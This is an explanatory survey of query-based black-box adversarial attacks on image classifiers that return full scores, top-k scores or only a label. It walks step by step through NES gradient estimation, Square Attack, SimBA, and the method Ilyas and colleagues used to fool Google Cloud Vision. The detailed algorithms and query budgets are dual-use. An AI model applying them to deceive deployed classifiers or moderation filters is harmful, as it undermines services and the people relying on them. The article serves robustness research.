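# Black-box attacks on classifiers that return only top-k scores or only a label: how far full-score techniques carry over

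## What does a classifier reveal to someone who can only query it?

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. The usual target in research is an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. How hard this is depends a good deal on what the model returns. Most published query-based attacks assume a score for every class, but many deployed services return only a few scores or a single label. It is not obvious in advance how many of the techniques built for full scores still work with these more limited outputs.

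### Scores, perturbations and budgets

The last step of a classifier's computation yields one raw number per class, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. Most classifiers then turn logits into scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

score of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_N))

The resulting scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people tend to read them as probabilities, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the response.

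An invented classifier with five classes receives a photograph of a tabby cat. Its logits are 3.0 for tabby cat, 2.2 for lynx, 1.0 for fox, 0.5 for dog and −1.0 for toaster. Softmax turns these into scores of 0.59, 0.27, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01, so the predicted label is tabby cat. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class, which for tabby cat is 0.59 − 0.27 = 0.32. An attacker who wants any other label has to push that margin below zero. The decision boundary is the set of images at which the predicted label changes.

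Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given a classifier f, a clean input x₀ and a bound ε, an adversarial example is any input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x₀). Some writers compare f(x) with the true label of x₀ instead of with f(x₀). The two definitions agree when f classifies x₀ correctly, and experimenters normally start attacks from such inputs.

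An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker must produce one chosen wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder. In the example, an untargeted attacker can aim for lynx, whose score is already close to the top, while an attacker who has chosen toaster must raise the lowest of the five scores above all the others.

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of a change to an image, as measured by a chosen norm. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can be small under one norm and large under the other. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three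 colours has 268,203 such values, so shifting every one by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 26. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, but an ℓ∞ distance of 1 is twenty times the budget. Success rates under different norms are therefore not comparable.

The query budget is the number of queries an attack may make on one input. Providers set rate limits and charge for queries, and a long run of near-identical pictures may look suspicious. Ilyas and colleagues calculated the cost of an attack using the prices of Clarifai, which sells image recognition through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet). Clarifai then charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance, so an attack that needed a million queries would have cost around $2,400 for one picture. The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which an attack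 succeeds within both budgets, so anyone quoting a rate should also give the two budgets.

### From a full vector down to one word

The feedback level is how much of its output a model returns per query. The table shows what an attacker would see at each level for the cat photograph, and then for a slightly altered copy in which the score for tabby cat is 0.02 lower and the score for toaster is 0.02 higher.

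| Feedback level | Original picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | tabby cat 0.59, lynx 0.27, fox 0.08, dog 0.05, toaster 0.01 | tabby cat 0.57, lynx 0.27, fox 0.08, dog 0.05, toaster 0.03 |
| Top-k scores, k = 3 | tabby cat 0.59, lynx 0.27, fox 0.08 | tabby cat 0.57, lynx 0.27, fox 0.08 |
| Top-k scores, k = 1 | tabby cat 0.59 | tabby cat 0.57 |
| Ranked labels, k = 3 | tabby cat, lynx, fox | tabby cat, lynx, fox |
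| One label | tabby cat | tabby cat |

With full scores, an attacker aiming for toaster learns that the alteration tripled the target's score and is worth pursuing. With only the top three, the same attacker sees the score for tabby cat fall and can work out that the two hidden classes gained 0.02 between them, but not which of them gained it. For an untargeted attacker, the top three scores are as useful here as the full vector, because calculating tabby cat's margin requires only the two highest scores. With only a label, the attacker gets the same response for both pictures and can't tell whether the alteration was a step in the right direction.

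The number of classes matters too. If a classifier has only two classes and their scores add up to 1, one score is enough to calculate the other. Clarifai's detector for unsafe images, another example from Ilyas and colleagues, is such a classifier.

Names for these levels vary. Ilyas and colleagues call the top-k setting "partial information" and use "label-only" for ranked lists of labels as well as single labels. Most writers reserve "label-only", or its synonyms "hard-label" and "decision-based", for one predicted label with no score. This narrower sense is more useful because a ranked list carries some extra information. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) follows a common scheme that divides black-box attacks into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based ones. The scheme has no separate category for an attacker who sees only some of the scores,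 which may be part of the reason the top-k setting is easy to overlook.

*GSBA^K* (2025) uses "top-k" in a different sense, to describe the goal of changing the model's top k predictions and not only the first. In the cat example with k = 2, the attacker wants to dislodge both tabby cat and lynx. The top-k setting instead describes what the attacker can see. The two are independent, so an attacker who sees every score can still pursue a top-3 goal.

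The terms "transfer" and "carry over" are also easy to confuse. An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one the attacker made it on. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses this definition, with the attacker making the picture on a surrogate, a model whose parameters the attacker can read. The attacker in that study sends the target no queries while making the picture, so the feedback level hardly matters. A technique carries over when the method itself, such as a way of estimating which direction to push the pixels, still works after the target starts returning less.

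### What services return in practice

Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service, fits the top-k setting, though less neatly than the invented example. According to Google Cloud's label-detection guide, a request returns at most ten labels by default, and the customer can ask for a different maximum. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018 that the number of labels varied from query to query. The guide's sample response for a street photograph lists Street at 0.873, Snapshot at 0.852, Town at 0.848, Night at 0.804 and Alley at 0.713.

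Those five scores add up to about 4.09, so they cannot be a softmax over competing classes. Google Cloud's reference page, *Method*, gives each score its own range from 0 to 1, and a picture can be a street, a town and a night scene at once. In the cat example, an attacker could calculate the total of the hidden scores from the visible ones, but that is impossible here because the scores have no fixed sum. It is also less clear what counts as a wrong label, because the true labels may still be on the list after an attacker pushes a false one to the top.

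In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues carried out a successful targeted attack on Google Cloud's label detection service. The service still returns a short list of scored labels, but Google Cloud announced an improved model for it in August 2024, so the attack succeeded against an earlier model than the one customers query now.

The same API has a feature whose feedback doesn't fit any row in the table. SafeSearch, which flags adult or violent content, returns a rating on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" instead of a number. Google says it does this to keep results stable across model upgrades. The rating tells an attacker less than a score would, but more than a yes or no.

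By default, Clarifai returns the 20 highest-scoring concepts (the company's word for classes), according to its *Advanced Inference Options* page, and a customer can also set a minimum score below which the service leaves concepts out. An older page of the documentation, *Prediction Parameters*, lets the customer set the maximum number of concepts anywhere from 1 to 200. It also describes an option to name particular concepts and receive the scores for those alone, and a separate request that returns the names of every concept in the model. An attacker who wants one specific wrong label could therefore get its score on every query, however low it ranked. Where a model supports this option, the service comes close to the full-score setting for a targeted attack, despite the cap.

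Top-k output also occurs outside image classification. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on copying models through their APIs, notes that commercial language models expose top-k log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the scores of the k most likely candidates for the next piece of text.

Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) repeats a common view that label-only attacks make the most practical assumptions, because real applications typically return only the label. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) states that computer-vision services often return top-k confidence scores. Google's and Clarifai's documentation supports the second view for services that developers pay to query. The first view fits finished applications better. Google Photos, as Ilyas and colleagues described it in 2018, tagged users' pictures with labels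 and showed no scores, and a face-recognition tool may report only match or no match. Documentation from two companies can't establish how common the top-k setting is, but it does show that large providers sell services that return top-k scores.

Full scores are rarer in public. They are available, for example, when a model has few classes, or when it runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the parameters. In the second case, the attacker can query as often as the hardware allows.

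### Where the research has gone

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023; short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security) is the most systematic account of which published attacks apply in each of these settings. It covers 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found by searching the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, then checking the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. Earlier surveys grouped attacks by method. *SoK* groups them by what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, on the grounds that comparing two attacks with different access does little to show which is better.

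Their taxonomy has four dimensions, including query access and API feedback. Query access is whether the attacker can try inputs on the target before sending the final one. Someone writing malware, for example, may have no way to test it against the victim's detector. API feedback is what the target returns: a single label, top-k scores, or the full score vector. They count k = 1 as top-k and rank it above the single label because the attacker also learns how confident the model is.

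The other two dimensions describe auxiliary data, which the attacker holds from the outset. Its quality is how much it overlaps with the target's training data: not at all, partly, or completely. Its quantity is either enough to train a useful model or not. Publicly available pretrained models complicate this, because an attacker can download a surrogate without owning any data. Suya and colleagues classify such attacks by the data used to train the downloaded model.

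Counting the references in their table by column, with a work that appears in two columns counted in each, gives the following distribution:

| Setting | Attacks |
|---|---|
| No queries to the target | 83 |
| Queries, full scores | 50 |
| Queries, label only | 30 |
| Queries, top-k scores | 1 |

The only top-k entry is the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The survey lists it as NES, after natural evolution strategies, the method the attack uses to estimate gradients from queries. The attack assumes no auxiliary data. Every other cell in the top-k column is empty, so up to 2023 the survey had found no attack designed for someone who sees only a few scores but also has some relevant images or a surrogate model.

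Suya and colleagues call this surprising, because they think top-k scores are the most likely feedback from a deployed classifier. An attacker who sees top-k scores can always discard them and run one of the 30 label-only attacks, and so can do at least as well as those attacks do. An attack that also uses the scores should do better, but when Suya and colleagues adapted a strong full-score attack to the top-k setting, a label-only attack mostly beat it.

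## How do attacks use a full set of scores?

An attacker who sees every score usually combines them into a single number, the loss, and then looks for a change to the image that lowers it. The two main methods are gradient estimation, which uses queries to estimate which direction lowers the loss fastest, and random search, which tries random changes and keeps each one that lowers the loss.

### The margin loss

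For an untargeted attack on a picture x with true class y, the usual loss is the margin of the true class:

L(x) = f_y(x) − (highest f_k(x) among the other classes)

Here f_k(x) is the score of class k. Fu and colleagues describe score-based attacks in general as attempts to minimise this quantity, which starts at 0.32 for the cat photograph. In a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the target's score from the highest score of any other class. With toaster as the target, the loss starts at 0.59 − 0.01 = 0.58.

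Some attacks take the logarithm of each score first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this in *ZOO*, an early black-box attack, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the score, which leaves the others too small to have much effect. With softmax scores, the difference between two logarithms equals the difference between the two logits, so the attacker can recover the gap of 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8 between tabby cat and lynx without seeing a logit. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) report that their attack, RIBA, needed 107 queries on average with the logarithm and 579 without it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

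### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Someone with access to the model's parameters can compute the whole list in one pass. A black-box attacker has to estimate it, and the most direct method is finite differences, which Chen and colleagues used:

slope for pixel value i ≈ (L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

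The vector e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the attacker nudges one pixel value up by h, then down by h, and compares the two losses. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. A 299 × 299 colour picture has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. At Clarifai's 2018 price, those queries would cost nearly $1,300. Comparing each nudged picture with the original instead takes 268,204 queries, but an attack may need hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient.

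Chen and colleagues' attack avoided computing full gradients by estimating the slopes for 128 randomly chosen pixel values, updating those values and moving on to another batch. For large pictures, it first looked for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, stretched to cover the whole image, and refined it later. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) reported in *Prior Convictions* that attacks on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, still took hundreds of thousands of queries.

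The same paper showed that most of this precision is unnecessary. It started with the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, and gave the rest random signs. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct. Moving every pixel value by 0.05 in the direction of its sign, in one step, made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the pictures.

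### The NES estimator

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, takes advantage of this tolerance by nudging all the pixel values at once. Ilyas and colleagues applied it to a quantity F(x), the score of the target class, which the attacker wants to raise. For m pairs of queries the estimate is

g = (1 / 2mσ) × sum over i of [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] · u_i

Each u_i is a noise pattern with one number for each pixel value, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and σ sets the pattern's strength. The attacker adds the pattern to the picture, separately subtracts it from the original picture, and compares the two scores. The pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it gave the higher score, and a negative weight otherwise.

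This works because, for a small σ, the difference between the two scores is close to 2σ times the slope of F in the direction u_i. Multiplying that slope by u_i and averaging over many patterns gives the gradient, because the parts of the patterns perpendicular to the gradient cancel out. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) derives the same result from a Taylor expansion of F. Pairing the samples reduces the noise, because otherwise each pattern would be weighted by F(x) plus a small change, and F(x) is usually much larger than the change.

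To work through an estimate by hand, suppose a picture has two pixels, both at 0.50. The target's score is 0.10, and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (0.4, −0.2). The attacker sets σ to 0.1 and draws two patterns.

| Pattern u | Score at x + 0.1u | Score at x − 0.1u | Difference / 0.2 | Times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.3 | (0.30, 0.15) |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.5 | (0.25, −0.75) |

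The last column averages (0.275, −0.30). Both signs are right, though the sizes are wrong. The first pattern alone would have pushed the second pixel the wrong way.

The attack uses only the signs. It performs projected gradient descent, in which each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount η and then clips the result to the perturbation budget:

new x = clip(x + η · sign(g), from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε)

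With η = 0.01, one step moves the two pixels to 0.51 and 0.49. Setting ε = 0.05 limits them to 0.55 and 0.45, which they would reach after five steps in the same direction.

In two dimensions NES saves no queries, since finite differences would also have taken four and given a better answer. Its advantage is that the number of patterns need not grow with the number of pixels. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate for pictures with 268,203 values. Such an estimate is extremely rough, and the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is typically about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The attack makes up for this by taking many steps. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a convolutional network (one that scans a picture with small filters), it succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

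In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES comes close to the least-squares estimate, which is the best an attacker can get from the same queries without knowing something about the gradient beforehand. Real gradients are partly predictable, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values and the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The Bandits attack uses both patterns. It cut the failure rate of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 from 22.2% to 4.6% within 10,000 queries, and the average number of queries for successful attacks fell from 1,735 to 1,117.

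*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the slopes, not their sizes. It starts with a random guess at all the signs, flips them all at once, and keeps the flip if it raises the classifier's loss, a measure of error that the attacker wants to increase. It then does the same with each half of the signs, each quarter, and so on. This is close to random search, because the attack uses each query only to decide whether to keep a change.

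### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known random search attack. It relies on the observation that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change nearly every pixel value by the full budget, either +ε or −ε, so there is little point in searching the values in between. The untargeted version works as follows.

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colour channels by +ε or −ε at random. Query the model and compute the margin loss.
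2. Pick a square at a random position. Its first size is 5% of the picture's area, which for a 299-pixel picture means a side of about 67 pixels.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square. Clip any pixel that leaves the valid range.
4. Query the model. If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, keep the square, and otherwise discard it.
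5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss is negative or the query budget runs out. The area of the squares halves at set points, the first after 10 rounds and the last after 8,000 of 10,000, by which time the side is about 4 pixels.

Suppose the best picture so far scores 0.55 for tabby cat and 0.29 for lynx, a loss of 0.26. A new square lowers tabby cat to 0.54 but also lowers lynx to 0.25. The loss rises to 0.29, so the attack discards the square even though the true class's score fell. The attack checks only whether the loss fell, so a fall of 0.001 and a fall of 0.1 lead to the same decision.

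The shape of the change matters because a compact block fills more of a convolutional network's small filters than scattered pixels do. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on the convolutional network ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own sign, took 401 queries on average, while changing the same number of pixels in squares, with one sign per colour channel, took 73.

In the original experiments, each attack had 10,000 queries per picture and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. These are the untargeted results for Square Attack and SignHunter, its closest rival on average queries:

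| Model | Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Inception-v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |

A median of 1 query means that the opening stripes fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the first query for at least half of the pictures, without using the scores. Square Attack's low query counts therefore partly reflect how sensitive convolutional networks are to stripes. Under the ℓ2 norm, where the attack needs a different kind of update, it failed on 7.1% of pictures for Inception-v3 and took 1,100 queries on average.

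Another advantage of random search over gradient methods is that misleading gradients don't affect it. On a handwritten-digit classifier with misleading gradients, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 59.8% of the pictures correctly classified, and Square Attack left 16.7%.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found the margin loss inefficient. They suspected that the strongest competitor keeps changing when there are 1,000 classes, so that a square which holds down one competitor undoes the effect of an earlier one. They replaced the margin with the cross-entropy loss, which for a target t is

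L(x) = −z_t + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_N))

With this loss, the attack succeeded against Inception-v3 on every picture, using a median of 2,859 queries. This is about a quarter of the NES median for the same model and perturbation budget, though the two attacks were tested on different samples of pictures. The targeted average of 4,584 queries is still 23 times the untargeted average.

### Where these attacks stand now

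Square Attack is still a standard baseline. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 29 query-based attacks, ranked it first among random searches and SignHunter first among gradient estimators. MCG, the best score-based attack overall, used surrogate models as well as queries. In 2026, Krone and colleagues called Square Attack the "long standing state of the art" and reran it. It fooled Inception-v3 on 99.6% of pictures with a median of 31 queries, close to the original result. Against ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, it succeeded on 99.9%, but the median rose to 102. Krone and colleagues attribute the higher median to the attack's stripes, which suit convolutional networks. RIBA had a lower median on ViT-B/16, 79, but a higher average, 311 against Square Attack's 204.

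*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also builds on the attack, applying it to the compressed representation inside an image generator instead of to the pixels. The choice of loss can still make a baseline look weaker than it is. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) ran the attack's targeted version with the margin loss and acknowledged that cross-entropy could have made it stronger. NES also compares reasonably well with newer methods of the same kind. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, Roith and colleagues found that it matched one and outperformed another.

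### Which scores does each loss need?

An attacker who receives softmax scores can compute the cross-entropy loss from the target's score alone. The formula uses the logits of all the classes, but softmax has already divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the loss equals minus the logarithm of the target's score. For toaster, the five logits give 1.0 + log(33.9) ≈ 4.5, and the unrounded score of 0.011 gives −log(0.011) ≈ 4.5 as well. The shortcut fails for services such as Google Cloud Vision, whose scores have no fixed sum.

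| Loss | True class | Target class | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted margin (Square Attack) | needed | – | needed |
| Targeted margin (ZOO) | only if it is the strongest competitor | needed | needed |
| Target's score (NES) | – | needed | – |
| Cross-entropy on the target, from softmax scores (targeted Square Attack) | – | needed | – |
| Cross-entropy on the target, from logits | needed | needed | needed, with all other classes |

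The untargeted margin needs only the two highest scores, but every targeted loss needs the target class's score, which is usually far down the ranking when the attack begins. If the service leaves that score out, none of the targeted attacks above can calculate its loss.

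## What breaks when only the top-k scores are visible?

The effect of seeing only the top-k scores depends mainly on whether the attack is targeted. Most untargeted attacks work much as they do with full scores, but targeted attacks usually need a new method to start at all.

### Untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds once another class outscores the true class. Until then, the true class has the highest score, so every response includes that score, even when k = 1. Suya and colleagues conclude that untargeted full-score attacks apply directly to the top-k setting, because most of them need only the true class's score.

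This is true of SimBA, a random search that Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). SimBA picks a random direction from a set of mutually perpendicular ones. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack adds 0.2 in that direction and keeps the change if the true class's score falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting 0.2, and if that doesn't lower the score, it moves on to another direction. It never uses a direction twice, so the ℓ2 size of the perturbation after T accepted changes is at most 0.2 × √T, or 4 after 400 changes.

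Against ResNet-50, the untargeted SimBA attack succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average of 1,665 queries and an average ℓ2 distance of 3.98. Guo and colleagues had access to every score, but the attack uses only the highest one, so it would have made the same queries and achieved the same results with k = 1.

An important exception is the margin loss, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes as widely used in score-based attacks. It needs only the top two scores, so Square Attack's untargeted version loses nothing as long as k is at least 2.

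With k = 1, the attacker can't see the runner-up's score and has to use the true class's score alone. This changes which steps the attack accepts. In the earlier Square Attack example, the attack discarded a square that lowered the tabby cat score by 0.01 but the lynx score by 0.04. An attacker who sees only the top score would keep that square, although it widens tabby cat's lead over lynx.

The top score is still a reasonable thing to minimise. Softmax scores add up to 1, so with N classes the highest score is always at least 1/N. If the attacker pushes the true class below 1/N, some other class must be on top. The true class cannot lose first place while its score is above 0.5, but below that the label could change anywhere down to 1/N. With five classes, tabby cat might lose first place at 0.45 or keep it until just above 0.2, depending on how the other four classes share the rest. With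 1,000 classes, the lower limit is 0.001. An attacker with k = 1 can't tell where in this range the label will change.

### Untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision

When a service gives a picture several correct labels, an untargeted attacker must first define success. Guo and colleagues tried to remove the three labels that Google Cloud Vision had scored highest for the original picture. Their loss was the highest score among those three. The attacker can no longer see a label's score once it drops off the list, but the goal was to remove the label anyway.

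SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 calls per picture. At the price quoted in the SimBA paper, 5,000 calls would have cost $7.50. A label-only attack run for comparison reached 25%. In the paper's example, the labels for a picture of camera equipment started with Camera Accessory at 87% before the attack and ended with Weapon and Gun at 94% each. The change is a little less dramatic than it looks, because Gun and Weapon were already on the original list, at 61% and 53%.

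*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) uses the same loss on the same service. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports 91% success on 100 pictures with the help of 20 surrogate models, but it counts any change to the first label as a success, so its figure is not comparable with the 70%. By that standard, the street photograph in Google's documentation would need only a small change, since lowering Street's score by 0.022 would put Snapshot first.

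### Why a targeted attack gets no signal

Suppose an attacker picks a random wrong label as the target for an ImageNet picture, and the classifier returns its top ten scores. Nine of the 999 wrong classes are on the list, so the chance of seeing the target's score is about 0.9%. With k = 1, the chance is zero.

The cat photograph illustrates the effect on a gradient estimate. The target is toaster, which scores 0.01. The attacker sees only the top three scores, the lowest of which is fox at 0.08, so toaster's score is hidden. The attacker counts a missing score as zero. The two pixels, the noise patterns and σ are the same as in the earlier NES example.

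| Pattern u | Toaster at x + 0.1u | Toaster at x − 0.1u | Contribution with full scores | Contribution with the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.013 | 0.007 | (0.030, 0.015) | (0, 0) |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.005 | 0.015 | (0.025, −0.075) | (0, 0) |
| Average | | | (0.0275, −0.030) | (0, 0) |

With full scores, the attacker learns to raise the first pixel and lower the second. With only the top three scores, toaster is missing from all four responses, so every difference is zero and the estimate gives the attack no direction to move in. More queries would only add more zeros, unless a pattern happened to lift toaster above fox. The nudges in a real attack are far too weak for that; Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001.

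Random search gets stuck in the same way. If the target class's score is always missing, the loss never changes, so Square Attack would discard every square it tries and keep its initial stripes.

The visible scores are a poor substitute for the target class's hidden score. An attacker who lowers the score for tabby cat will probably end up with lynx, which is a success only for an untargeted attack. An attacker could also try to raise the total of the hidden scores. In the cat example that total covers only dog and toaster, but with 1,000 classes and k = 3 it covers 997 classes, and a rise could come from almost any of them.

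### Starting from a picture of the target

Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem by starting from a photograph of a toaster instead of the cat photograph. "Toaster" is therefore on the list from the start, and the attack keeps it there while gradually turning the image into the cat.

The attack alternates between two operations. One reduces the allowed distance ε from the clean picture as far as possible while the target stays in the top k:

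ε_t = the smallest ε′ for which the target is still in the top k after clipping x_(t−1) to within ε′ of the clean picture

The other looks for the picture within the current distance that gives the target the highest score:

x_t = the picture within ε_(t−1) of the clean picture that maximises the target's score

An attacker can't compute an exact solution to either problem from queries, so the attack takes small steps on both. The version that Ilyas and colleagues ran works as follows.

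1. Take a picture of the target class and clip every pixel value to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the clean picture.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score with NES, using 50 queries.
3. Take a step that should raise the score, clip the result to the current ε, and check that the target is still in the top k.
4. If it isn't, try smaller steps. If even the smallest step fails, go back to the previous picture, undo the last reduction of ε, and halve the size of future reductions.
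5. Reduce ε, at first by 0.001 per round, and return to step 2. Stop when ε has reached 0.05 and the target is the top label.

Clipping moves the picture from the toaster photograph toward the cat photograph. If a pixel value is 0.2 in the cat photograph and 0.9 in the toaster photograph, it starts at 0.7, the highest value within 0.5 of the cat's. By the end, when ε is 0.05, it can be at most 0.25. Each reduction of ε makes the picture look more like a cat and tends to lower toaster's score, and each gradient step recovers some of the lost score.

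Here is an invented run with k = 1. To keep it short, ε falls by 0.10 at a time instead of 0.001.

| ε | Response | What the attacker does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | toaster 0.82 | Raises toaster to 0.90, then reduces ε |
| 0.40 | toaster 0.63 | Raises toaster to 0.78, then reduces ε |
| 0.30 | tabby cat 0.47 | Smaller steps fail too, so goes back to the picture at 0.40 and halves the reduction |
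| 0.35 | toaster 0.55 | Raises toaster to 0.70, then reduces ε |
| 0.30 | toaster 0.51 | Continues |

The third row shows why the attacker needs to back off when toaster drops off the list. Toaster's score might then be 0.46 or 0.05, and the attacker can't tell which. A new gradient estimate couldn't show how to bring it back either. The only safe place to continue from is the last picture with toaster on the list.

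When k = 1, the list contains only the predicted label, so the attack keeps only pictures that the classifier labels "toaster", and only their resemblance to the cat changes. With a larger k, toaster may drop lower on the list during the attack, which then has to return it to first place before stopping.

Unlike full-score attacks, the method needs a picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Such a picture is easy to find for a toaster, but harder if the target is a particular person's face in a recognition system. Targeted label-only attacks often start from the same kind of picture, and *GuidedRay* (2026) still assumes that the attacker has at least one. Ilyas and colleagues also adapted their algorithm to the label-only setting, using a substitute for the missing score.

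### What the detour costs

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with k = 1, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, a random target class for each, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Their full-score attack had succeeded on 99.2%, with a median of 11,550. Seeing only the top score instead of all of them thus multiplied the median by 4.3 and raised the number of failures from about 8 to 64 per 1,000 images. Both attacks could run up to a large query cap, so an attacker limited to fewer queries would succeed less often in either setting.

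Many of the extra queries are probably due to the number of rounds the attack needs. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that is 22,500 queries, about twice the full-score attack's median, before counting any checks or failed steps. This estimate is rough because the released code includes optimisations that the published algorithm leaves out.

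An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports the same kind of test with k = 10. It gives means, while the 2018 paper gives medians.

| Scores returned | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 24,780 |
| Top 10 | 95.5% | not given | 104,342 |
| Top 1 | 93.6% | 49,624 | not given |

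The mean with ten scores is 4.2 times the full-score mean, and the median with one score is 4.3 times the full-score median, so the nine additional scores seem to have made little difference. This is plausible because the algorithm uses only the target's score and whether the target is on the list. A larger k helps only by letting the target fall further in the ranking before it drops off the list. But the two results come from different versions of the paper, and the settings may have changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of k.

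### The demonstration on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also tried their attack on Google Cloud Vision, which was harder to attack than Inception-v3. They had no complete list of its labels, and the service didn't return a fixed number of them, so the cutoff for a label to appear in the results could change.

They chose a photograph of skiers, which the service had labelled "skiing" and "ski" among other things, and picked "dog" as the target. Dog didn't appear anywhere in the original output. The attack started from a photograph that the service did label as a dog and ended with a picture that looks like the skiers. For the final picture the service returned these labels:

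| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog Like Mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |
| Ice | 65% |
| Fun | 60% |
| Freezing | 60% |
| Glacial Landform | 50% |

The skiing labels are gone and the top two labels are wrong, so the targeted attack succeeded. The service still detected the snow, but the algorithm only has to bring "dog" to the top, not remove every correct label.

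LabSix, the research group that Ilyas and colleagues belonged to, offered both pictures for download in its 2017 post *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*, so readers at the time could check the result by submitting them to Google's public demo.

The demonstration shows that a targeted attack on a commercial top-k service was possible, but not how well it would have worked on other pictures. Ilyas and colleagues give no success rate for Google Cloud Vision and no query count for the skiers. The 93.6% success rate on Inception-v3 is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on Google's service, where they also allowed an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, twice the budget in their ImageNet tests.

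The 2017 version also includes an untargeted example on the same service. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a rifle and minimised the highest score among labels related to guns, again with a budget of 0.1, until those labels left the list. They did not need to start from a picture of another class, because the scores they wanted to lower were visible from the first query.

### Dropping the need to resemble a given picture

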